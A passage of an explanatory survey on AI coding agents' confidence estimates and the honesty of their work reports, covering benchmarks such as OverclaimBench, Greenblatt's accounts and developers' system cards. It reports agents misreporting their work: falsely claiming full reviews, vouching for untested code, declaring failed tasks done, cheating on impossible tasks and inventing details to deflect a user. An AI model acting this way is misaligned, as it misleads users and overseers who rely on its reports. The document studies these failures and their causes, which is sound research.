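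The researchers had a second instance of the same model estimate the working agent's chance of success, rather than asking the working agent itself. They varied what the second instance could see. Before the work, it had the task description and the existing code. During the work, it read the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the working agent's steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch. It could read and search files but couldn't run code or tests.

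The table gives the average estimates before and after the work. The last column comes from a review in which the researchers told the model to look for bugs first.

| Model | Success rate | Before the work | Ordinary review | Bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Among estimates made before or after the work, the best Brier score was 0.26, for Claude's bug-finding reviews. Always answering 50% would have scored slightly better. Some of the overconfidence could come from tests that rejected patches that did what the task description asked, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of 34 to 55 points in the ordinary reviews.

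The reviews would be a poor basis for accepting patches automatically. In the ordinary reviews, 72% of the failed patches received an estimated chance of success of at least 70%. The three models produced 84 working patches and 216 failures, so a team that accepted every patch rated 70% or higher would accept about 156 failures. Even if all 84 working patches also met that threshold, only 35% of the accepted patches would work, compared with 28% if the team accepted everything.

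### Estimates before the work and reviews after it

The reviewer had more information after the work than before it, but its later estimates were no better at separating successes from failures. The table gives the AUROC for each kind of estimate, with 95% confidence intervals where Kaddour and colleagues report them.

| Model | Before the work | Ordinary review | Bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|
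| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

For all three models, the estimate made before the work had a slightly higher AUROC than the ordinary review. None of the differences is statistically significant, because each model succeeded on only 22 to 35 tasks. The agreement among the models is weak evidence, because all three would differ in the same direction about one time in four even if timing had no effect, and their results are not independent because they attempted the same tasks. In the abstract on the ICLR conference site, Kaddour and colleagues state without qualification that the earlier estimates discriminate better, but in the full paper they say only that the earlier estimates tend to do so.

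A task from the web browser qutebrowser shows how seeing a patch might make an estimate worse. The agent had to add support for a new dark-mode setting in the browser's underlying engine. Before the agent started, the estimator gave it a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, that the agent would have to know the exact name of an engine setting without looking it up. After it finished, the reviewer saw a tidy patch that handled different engine versions, wrote that the "logic seems sound" and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

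Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch anchors the reviewer, which then gives less weight to what made the task hard, but their one chosen example can't show how often this happens. They also tried combining the two estimates. Taking the lower one gave a better ECE than the ordinary review for GPT (0.32 instead of 0.42) and Claude (0.31 instead of 0.37). Taking the higher one gave the best AUROC for both, at 0.68 and 0.65, but also the most overconfidence. The AUROC result may be due to chance because there were so few successes.

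### Telling the reviewer to look for bugs

An ordinary reviewer tends to look for signs that a patch is right, so Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewer to find problems, such as unusual inputs that the patch didn't handle, and to report them before giving an estimate.

On one task, a patch for the book catalog OpenLibrary had to make a missing identifier appear in search results. The patch added one line, which put the identifier on the list of fields the search fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer read further and found that the code that prepares the output would still omit the identifier. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

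This instruction lowered ECE for every model. A uniform fall in confidence would be enough to do that, but a larger fall for failed patches would also help to tell them from working ones. Let $d_{\text{fail}}$ be the average fall in confidence for failed patches and $d_{\text{pass}}$ the average fall for working ones. The gap between the average estimates for working and failed patches then changes by

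$$\Delta_{\text{gap}}=d_{\text{fail}}-d_{\text{pass}}.$$

| Model | ECE, ordinary | ECE, bug-finding | Fall, working patches | Fall, failed patches | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.42 | 0.30 | 11 points | 12 points | +1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66 | 0.53 | 5 points | 18 points | +13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 8 points | 16 points | +8 |

GPT improved almost entirely by lowering its estimates uniformly, and its AUROC didn't rise. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for failed patches than for successful ones. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 (p = 0.18) and Claude's from 0.55 to 0.64 (p = 0.09). Neither increase is statistically significant, though both look like real gains in discrimination.

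If bug-finding only lowers a model's confidence uniformly, a developer can get the same benefit more easily by using past results to correct the model's estimates. Platt scaling does this by fitting an S-shaped curve that converts stated confidence into the success rate that usually goes with it. It gave an ECE of 0.01 on GPT's ordinary reviews, compared with 0.30 for bug-finding. But the AUROC was only 0.58, so the corrected estimates would still be of little use for choosing which patches to accept.

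Bug-finding also costs more, at $0.52 per review instead of $0.23, because the reviewer takes almost twice as many steps. Bug-finding reduced the share of failed patches rated 70% or higher from 72% to 45%. The acceptance rule above would still let through about 97 failed patches, so at most 46% of accepted patches would work.

Asking several models doesn't solve the problem either. Before the work, the three models' estimates fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of tasks, but Kaddour and colleagues count only 13% of those agreements as correct. In the bug-finding reviews, the models agreed on 44% of tasks and were correct in 38% of those cases. Agreement was rarer in the reviews but more often correct, though part of the difference could be because the reviews came after the work.

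### Do models overrate their own patches?

Kaddour and colleagues tested whether self-preference could explain the overconfidence. On 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini each reviewed their own patches and the other's. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%.

GPT's 23-point preference for its own patches is statistically significant, but it isn't clear evidence of favoritism. Some of the preference was probably deserved, because GPT's success rate on the full set of 100 tasks was 13 points higher than Gemini's. Gemini also preferred GPT's patches, by 19 points, so the simplest explanation is that they looked better to both models. Each model was overconfident about the other's patches as well as its own, which supports Kaddour and colleagues' conclusion that self-preference can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

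### Confidence during the work

The estimates during the work look quite different from those before and after it.

| Model | Success rate | Before | 25% of steps | 50% | 75% | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell over the run in 71% of GPT's cases and 97% of Claude's, a decline Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". Claude was overconfident by 31 points at the first checkpoint but underconfident by the last.

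The decline in confidence was little help in predicting which runs would fail. Average confidence never differed by more than five points between successful and failed runs. Claude's confidence fell more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). Only Gemini's estimates became better at separating the two, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64. At the last checkpoint, AUROC was 0.53 for GPT and 0.52 for Claude.

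Barkan and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their third experiment, ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software issues. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. The researchers asked the agent how likely it was to resolve the issue after every call and again after it submitted a patch.

All the models were overconfident, and every Claude Sonnet model became more so as it worked. Only GPT 4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first raised their AUROC, a measure of how well their estimates separated successes from failures. Their confidence then rose slowly on the tasks they would fail, and their AUROC fell below its starting value. For several of them, AUROC recovered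 when the researchers asked them to reflect on the submitted patch. Reasoning models did not estimate their success better than the other models, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting than after their first tool call. This is evidence against a general rule that earlier estimates discriminate better. The result comes from about five times as many tasks as Kaddour and colleagues used, but the agents had already started work when they gave the earlier estimate.

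The conflicting findings on mid-task confidence have several possible explanations, the most obvious being who made the estimate. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the working agent judged its own progress in a conversation that contained its actions and earlier estimates. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, a second instance that had not done the work read the record. Ownership bias and a tendency to stay consistent with earlier text could both raise the working agent's confidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), which also found stated confidence consistently above success rates, suggests that an agent committed to an action has more reason to defend it than to criticize it.

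In an experiment by Khullar and colleagues, models judged the correctness of their own patches for SWE-bench tasks best when the patch appeared in a new conversation. AUROC was 0.99 in that case, compared with 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. But a new conversation isn't enough on its own, since Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers also had one and scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Khullar and colleagues gave the models the relevant files and had them write each patch in a single action, which may have made the failed patches easier to recognize.

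The tasks and questions also differed. Barkan and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a large share of which current systems solve, whereas Kaddour and colleagues used SWE-bench Pro, where they put the best models' success at 23% to 44%. A long record of failed attempts on a hard task gives an observer more reasons for doubt. Kaddour and colleagues also asked the second instance to consider signs of confusion, while Barkan and colleagues told the agent how many tool calls it had used and that it had more available than it strictly needed.

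The two studies also measured progress differently. Kaddour and colleagues' last checkpoint came at 75% of each run, when no agent had finished. Barkan and colleagues averaged by number of tool calls and carried forward an agent's last estimate once it submitted its patch, so their later averages include agents that had already finished. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, confidence was also high again after the work was done, so some of the disagreement may come from combining finished and unfinished runs. Neither study varied these features one at a time. An experiment could show how much the estimator's role contributes by giving a second instance the records from Barkan and colleagues' experiment and asking it the same question after each tool call.

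### Small models and a frontier model

Overconfidence matters more if it is largest in the models that developers would most like to use for cheap, routine work. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models with a larger one on terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands to configure systems, repair code or process data. The small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, each have 9 billion parameters. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training for this kind of work. The larger model, GLM-5.2, has 744 billion parameters and was one of the strongest open models on these tasks.

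Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description, without access to the computer it would work on. The researchers averaged five estimates per task and compared them with the model's success rate over up to 32 attempts. TBLite has 100 tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 harder ones. Each average estimate below is the success rate plus the reported gap.

| Benchmark | Model | Success rate | Average estimate | Overconfidence (points) |
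|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | +13 |
| TBLite | Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | +22 |
| TBLite | Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | +38 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 62% | 77% | +15 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tmax-9B | 32% | 56% | +24 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 22% | 63% | +41 |

The models' estimates reflected differences in difficulty between benchmarks much better than differences in ability between models. On the harder benchmark, every model's estimates fell almost as much as its success rate, so overconfidence grew by only two or three percentage points. On TBLite, Qwen3.5-9B's average estimate was six points below GLM-5.2's, although its success rate was 31 points lower. Both models estimated an 88% chance of success on one task that involved logging in to a network service. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

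The further training behind Tmax-9B improved both its performance and its estimates. On TBLite, its success rate was 13 points higher than Qwen3.5-9B's, and its average estimate was three points lower. The comparison includes only one large model, so it is hard to say how much of GLM-5.2's advantage comes from size.

### When to stop, retry or hand a task over

An agent partway through a task can carry on, start again, pass the task to a stronger model or give up. As with the paid contracts, overestimating its chances can lead it to spend money on work it should abandon. Claude Opus 4.5 instead underestimated its chances three-quarters of the way through its runs. Its estimates averaged 17%, but 27% of the runs succeeded, so a rule that stopped runs rated below 20% would often have stopped them too soon.

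Raghu, Pandey and Pandey warn in *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* that an agent's running confidence can look acceptable on standard scores such as AUROC and ECE and still be badly wrong as a probability when someone has to make a decision.

If an agent overestimates its chance of success by the same amount whether it continues or restarts, the errors cancel when it compares the two options. The decision to retry then depends on whether the agent can tell a bad attempt from a good one at the same task. The AUROC figures in Kaddour and colleagues' study don't measure this ability. They compare one task with another, so an estimator can score well by recognizing which tasks are hard.

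In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) used 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents to test failure prediction separately across different tasks and among runs at the same task. They trained monitors to predict failure from the early part of a run, which is a different signal from stated confidence. After 20,000 tokens, the monitors ranked runs across different tasks slightly better than predictions based on the task description alone (an AUROC of 0.61 compared with 0.57 on the main dataset). For runs at the same task, their AUROC was about 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

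In 216 of 224 combinations of agent, budget and threshold, letting runs continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost than restarting them based on these predictions. A restart discards the work already done and leaves less of the budget for the new attempt. On the main dataset, with a limit of 75,000 tokens, letting runs continue solved 46.2% of tasks, while restarting the lower-rated half solved 41.5%.

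Making several complete attempts works better, provided something can identify a successful one. Suvarna and colleagues found that a single attempt by Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 42% of the time on TBLite tasks, while at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 85% of the tasks. The model reached 54% when it chose among its own 32 attempts, and GLM-5.2 reached 65% when it chose among the same attempts. A developer could therefore use a small model to produce attempts and a stronger one to select among them, but even GLM-5.2 missed the available successes on about 20% of all the tasks.

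Stopping because the work is done is a separate decision, and agents can make it too late. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen3.6-27B would submit a patch once it had passed tests that the agent itself had run. Asked at that point whether to submit, the agent answered yes in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. In 61% to 72% of the cases where it continued, the patch already passed the benchmark's hidden tests. Continuing doesn't necessarily indicate low confidence in the patch, because the standard instructions told the agent to test unusual cases before finishing.

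Stopping the agent once the same patch had passed its tests twice saved 20.8% of the cost, compared with 14.0% when a fresh instance of the model decided whether to stop. In a later test on 386 new runs, the rule saved 22.8% and the share of tasks solved fell by one percentage point, though the true loss could be more than two points. Passing the agent's own tests is also limited evidence that a patch is correct, since about 30% of the runs that passed them failed the hidden tests.

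A developer can decide whether to hand a task to a stronger model by comparing each model's estimate of its own chance of success. On TBLite, the average estimate is only 6 percentage points higher for GLM-5.2 than for Qwen3.5-9B, but the actual success rate is 31 points higher. If the extra cost of using GLM-5.2 equals 15% of the value of a success, a developer relying on these averages would keep tasks with Qwen3.5-9B, even though handing them over would be worth the cost on average. Records of both models on similar tasks could help the developer correct this average error, but deciding which individual tasks to hand over would still require estimates that better separate the tasks each model will complete from those it will fail.

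Agents cannot finish some tasks without a person's help, however long they work. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave agents tasks of this kind, such as repairing a file they had no permission to change. The agents almost always found enough evidence that they needed help, but 34.0% of runs continued until they had used up their budget. Adding a tool for handing the task to a person cut that share to 6.7%, without changing how the models estimate their chances. The effect varied by model, and Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool. The tool also led to a few handoffs on tasks where the agent would have recovered by itself. In 35.7% of the handoff reports, the agent only partly described what it had done and tested, which the person taking over needs to know.

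## Agents that report work they did not do

When an agent has worked alone for a long time, its final report is often all the user reads about the work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether such reports are true. They count a report as overclaiming when the record of the agent's actions contradicts it, regardless of the agent's intent or the quality of its work.

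The OverclaimBench benchmark has five scenarios in which an agent reviews a set of files containing planted defects and writes a short brief.

| Scenario | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
| Infrastructure review | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
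| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch request checks permission for the first account only |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
| Sprint planning for a software team | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while failing |

Twelve models attempted each scenario 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the first three scenarios. This left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their developers' command-line programs, such as Claude Code, and the four open models ran in Claude Code. The tasks were long but feasible, since even the largest set of files took up only 76% of the smallest context window (the text a model can take in at once) among the proprietary models. The prompt also asked the agent to describe the scope of its review.

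A program then checked the record of each run. It counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to that file, including in a search result. If any file remained unopened, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's report with the list of opened and unopened files to judge whether the agent had falsely claimed a full review, failed to mention that it was incomplete, or admitted that it was. Smyth and colleagues call the first two kinds of report misleading.

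### False claims and silence

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports on those runs were misleading. Every column in the table except the last gives an outcome as a share of all the model's runs.

| Model | Left files unopened | Claimed a full review | Left the gap out | Admitted the gap | Misleading, among runs with unopened files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
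| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 36% | 0% | 25% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 31% | 8% | 21% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 35% | 5% | 20% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 39% | 1% | 13% | 75% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 8% | 54% | 20% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 42% | 5% | 10% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 48% | 14% | 13% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 42% | 15% | 10% | 85% |
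| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 28% | 46% | 8% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 34% | 22% | 3% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 44% | 31% | 3% | 96% |

A good reviewer may search for likely problems instead of opening every file, but the report should say so. Some reports were much more misleading than others. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and wrote that it had read all 240 in full. On the release check, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but didn't mention that it had left 85 of them unopened. Counting only explicit false claims lowers the rate of misleading reports from 80.4% to 52.8% of the runs with unopened files, or 35.9% of all runs. By that count, Grok 4.6 looks like the most honest model, because it usually didn't mention the unopened files instead of claiming to have read them.

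The benchmark leniently counts a review as complete if the model has seen some part of every file. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it had read all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of their lines, and its review counted as complete. Of the runs that opened every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines.

The verdicts are fairly stable. Opus 4.8 judged each of the 774 reports eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had made a false claim or only failed to mention the gap. This consistency does not show that the verdicts are correct.

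Agents that had read less than a tenth of the text falsely claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Some agents were precise about what they had skipped. In one proof review, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named the 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap.

### Did the false claims cause missed defects?

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

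| Report | Chances to find a defect | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Every file opened | 1,055 | 32.4% |
| Gap left out | 650 | 42.0% |
| Full review falsely claimed | 1,237 | 58.2% |
| Gap admitted | 478 | 76.8% |

The ratio doesn't show that the false claim caused the misses. An agent that skips files will miss the defects in them, and skipping files also makes a claim of full review false. The agents that admitted a gap missed even more, partly because many of them were reviewing proofs, where the defects were hardest to find.

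A rough calculation shows that skipping could account for the whole difference. Agents missed 16.8% of defects when they had seen all the lines needed to identify them, and 98.2% when they hadn't. If those two rates were the same for every kind of report, and $u$ is the share of defects whose evidence the agent had not fully seen, then

$$\text{share missed}=0.168\,(1-u)+0.982\,u.$$

A miss rate of 58.2% requires $u$ to be about 51%, and a miss rate of 32.4% requires about 19%. Smyth and colleagues don't give $u$ for each kind of report, so this is only a possible explanation, but a difference in $u$ of that size would account for the whole gap in miss rates, even if the false claim had no effect.

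The false claim does harm later, because a user who believes that the agent read every proof has no reason to have someone read the 113 it left unread. Of the 1,702 defects that agents missed, 58% were in runs with misleading reports and 22% were in runs where the agent admitted a gap in its report.

An agent can also give a false account of a file it has read. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to sign off, in some of its reports it restated the faulty step correctly, without mentioning the change, and then approved the proof. In those reports it also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one that had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the proof as written.

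### The effect of subagents

Many agents can start subagents, which are additional model instances that each do part of the work. In a second experiment with 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade six Claude and GPT models to use subagents.

| Result | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
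| Runs with unopened files, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports, among those runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, among all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty, because the reviews that were still incomplete became more likely to be misleading. Users were still less likely to receive a misleading report overall, because agents with subagents completed far more of the reviews. The exception was Sonnet 5, which produced 45 misleading reports out of 100 without subagents and 48 with them.

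An agent that delegates may also not know what its subagents skipped. It may repeat a subagent's claim of full coverage in good faith, which is careless but different from misreporting its own reading. Agents that worked alone had no subagents' claims to repeat, and four-fifths of their incomplete reviews were misleading too.

### How often agents overclaim in ordinary work

OverclaimBench's rates don't carry over to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues used large sets of files and spread the evidence across them, partly because agents didn't reliably overclaim on simpler ones. They also adjusted the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

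Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 randomly sampled work reports against records of the agents' sessions with developers. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) reports severe misrepresentation of success in only around 2% of 8,600 real sessions. The two results are compatible because the first study counts any claim that goes beyond the evidence, however minor, while the second counts only severe cases.

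Yang and colleagues also collected 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Overstated success was the most common kind, at 69.3%. In one case, an agent reported that it had fixed an error about missing database tables. The user restarted the server and got the same error, and the agent only then found that its new code discarded every command it was meant to run. Resolving such a problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and about 13 minutes of the agent's time. This sample probably overrepresents false success, since users are likely to object when they find that something doesn't work but may not notice a wrong technical explanation.

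In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, the records contradicted nine of the final reports, and all nine had claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but it suggests that the agents were not merely careless, since careless agents would be expected to sometimes report less than they had done. In four of the six unsupported reports on newly built agents, the model vouched for code that had never run in its final form. In another, Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent complete and validated, with all its citations working, one round after a judge had told it that no citations matched.

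A false report is easier to catch than a badly calibrated estimate, because the evidence is already in the record of the work. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to pick out each checkable claim and compare it with that record. It scored 93% on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The detector can work only where the record contains the relevant evidence, which is harder to arrange for a research conclusion than for a test run.

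### Greenblatt's account of overselling

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, described similar behavior in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He bases this account mostly on his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He writes that the models oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, especially on large tasks whose results are hard to check.

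In one example, Greenblatt wanted to be able to interrupt a program, so he asked Opus 4.5 to convert it to asynchronous code, which can handle several operations at once. The model added asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. The model's summary described its changes as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it answered that it hadn't.

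Another model ran a script to set up new machines, saw error messages showing that it had failed, and reported that the task was done. A third merged several solutions to a problem without mentioning that one of them got its high score by cheating, though the model said so as soon as he asked. He also tried to make agents finish their work by letting them exit only after they wrote a sentence declaring that the task and every item on a checklist were complete, but they sometimes wrote it when it was false.

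Greenblatt says he has almost never seen a model volunteer doubts about the quality of its own work. He calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that training caused it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader can't tell finished work from work that only looks finished, it rewards both.

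The incentive can be written as a simple inequality. Suppose a grader gives a reward of $s$ to a report of complete work and a smaller reward of $h$ to a report that admits a gap. It catches a false claim of completion with probability $d$ and then gives nothing. The false claim earns more on average when

$$(1-d)\,s>h,\qquad\text{or}\qquad d<1-\frac{h}{s}.$$

If an honest report of partial work earns 40% of the full reward, lying earns more on average unless the grader catches at least 60% of false claims. A grader can easily reach that rate when tests can show whether the work was done, but perhaps not when it has to judge a research report. This fits Greenblatt's impression that false reporting is worst on work that is hard to check.

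Another possibility, according to Smyth and colleagues, is that the training tasks were so easy that models always did the work they reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would appear only on longer tasks. Better graders on the same easy tasks wouldn't help. Neither study tests whether training is the cause.

Greenblatt warns that his use is not typical. He often gives models very hard tasks, many of them outside ordinary software engineering, and lets groups of agents run on their own for long periods. He expects people who work closely with a model on normal programming tasks to see much less of the problem. His unusually detailed examples are good evidence that the behavior occurs, but they can't show how common it is.

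He gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behavior would be greatly reduced, and about 45% that it would be almost eliminated, on tasks as hard for the newer models as his were for Opus 4.6. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling. He also thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about the answer. Five months later, OverclaimBench found the problem in Opus 5 and Fable 5, but its tasks differ from his and the year isn't over.

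### Dishonesty or a limit of ability?

The replies to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* disagree more about what the behavior means than about whether it occurs. An employee of an AI company accepted the description and wrote that it made him think the problem was more common than he had believed. But he still called current models "pretty aligned", because they seem to follow crude habits learned in training rather than a plan to deceive. They usually admit a failure when asked directly, which he thinks makes the problem easier to detect and less dangerous. Greenblatt largely agreed that the behavior isn't strategic.

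Others attributed at least part of the problem to limited capability. In a reply, Wei Dai distinguishes a model that doesn't try hard from one that tries and makes innocent mistakes. He suggests the second may be the more serious problem, since its bad solutions would look good to people and to the model itself. Greenblatt also writes that in many of his examples he can't tell how much of the problem comes from a lack of ability.

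Lack of ability can explain why an agent fails to finish a task, but it doesn't explain why the agent leaves the failure out of its report, unless the agent has lost track of what it did. OverclaimBench gives some evidence that losing track isn't the main cause. Among runs with unopened files, the more capable models within the Claude and GPT families were about as likely to mislead as the weaker ones. If losing track were the main cause, we would expect the more capable models to mislead less often.

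Greenblatt's observation that models admit the gap when asked also suggests that they have the information. The evidence would be stronger if he had also asked agents that had finished, because a model might take "did you complete the full instructions?" as a hint that something is missing and answer no in either case. He reports a related problem, in which asking a model to look for issues sometimes led it to assume that there was one.

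Models do not always admit what they did wrong. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who used Claude to help write a theoretical paper, reported that it had adjusted parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors. Later, when it drew an uncertainty band, it left out one source of uncertainty because the effect seemed too large, then smoothed the curve to make it look better. When he had asked it to check again for mistakes, it had found none. He concluded that he would have to check every step himself.

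Other users who replied to the post had mixed experiences. One wrote that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke a test and then called it a "pre-existing failure", almost never checking whether the test had failed before. Another found that Opus 4.7, released a few days after the post, was better at completing entire tasks. A third pointed out that employees also hide mistakes to look competent, and that the habit may be easier to correct in a model than in an organization. These replies make it less likely that Greenblatt's experience is unique to him, but people with complaints are more likely to reply than people without them.

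### Developers' own findings

The developers acknowledge the behavior. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its system cards for Sonnet 5 and Fable 5, and warns in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors it found in GPT-5.6's coding work.

Anthropic's monitoring of internal use, described earlier, found seriously misleading accounts of how Opus 5 had reached an answer in fewer than 0.01% of completions. On OverclaimBench, 59% of Opus 5's incomplete reviews were misleading. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of everything the model wrote in ordinary use and counts only severe cases, while the second is a share of only the runs in which the model hadn't finished the review. Neither figure predicts how an agent will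 report a long research project.

Greenblatt found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much less honest than their system cards had led him to expect. He attributes this partly to his unusual tasks and partly to Anthropic improving its models on the measures it reports. He says commercial incentives may also play a role. He is similarly cautious about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic called it its best-aligned model on nearly every measure, but it still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, roughly as often as earlier models.

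Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7, as quoted in a reply, also describes a version of Mythos Preview that had never started part of a task. When the user asked why it was taking so long, the model invented technical details and said that checking on the work would delay it further. Anthropic notes that the examples in that part of the card come from various versions of the model, so they don't show how the released version behaves.

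OpenAI has tried to train the behavior away. Its earlier model o3 made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It therefore included impossible tasks in the training of o3's successor, GPT-5 Thinking, and rewarded the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out later, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench were misleading. The training may still have helped, but honesty about impossible tasks evidently didn't extend to reviews that the models could have finished and didn't.

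### Confessions

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI also propose asking the model for a second report, called a confession. After finishing its answer, the model has to say how well it followed its instructions and where it fell short. During training, a grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer.

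The separation is meant to remove the reason to lie. In the inequality above, an agent that admits a gap in its report gives up the chance of $s$ and receives $h$. With a separate confession, it keeps whatever its answer earned and gains a further reward for honesty. The scheme still needs a grader that can recognize an honest confession. The researchers assume that admitting misconduct is usually an easier way to earn the reward than inventing a story to hide it, and they found some support for this, mainly in cases of serious misconduct.

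Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to give honest confessions about its answers, then tested it in situations unlike its training, including tasks that invited it to cheat or make up facts. When the model lied or left out a shortcoming in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession. The training made the confessions only modestly more honest.

A confession doesn't make the original report more honest, so it helps only if a person or a monitoring program reads it and acts on it. It also can't reveal an error the model hasn't noticed. For example, a model might approve a faulty proof because it misread the wrong step as the correct one.

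## Models that grade and revise their own answers

Developers use language models to grade other models' answers, to choose among drafts and to produce scores for training. A judge that favors its own answers can distort all three uses. This preference is hard to identify as bias, because the judge's answers may be better. For example, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches above Gemini 3 Pro's, but its patches also succeeded more often.

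### Recognition or familiarity?

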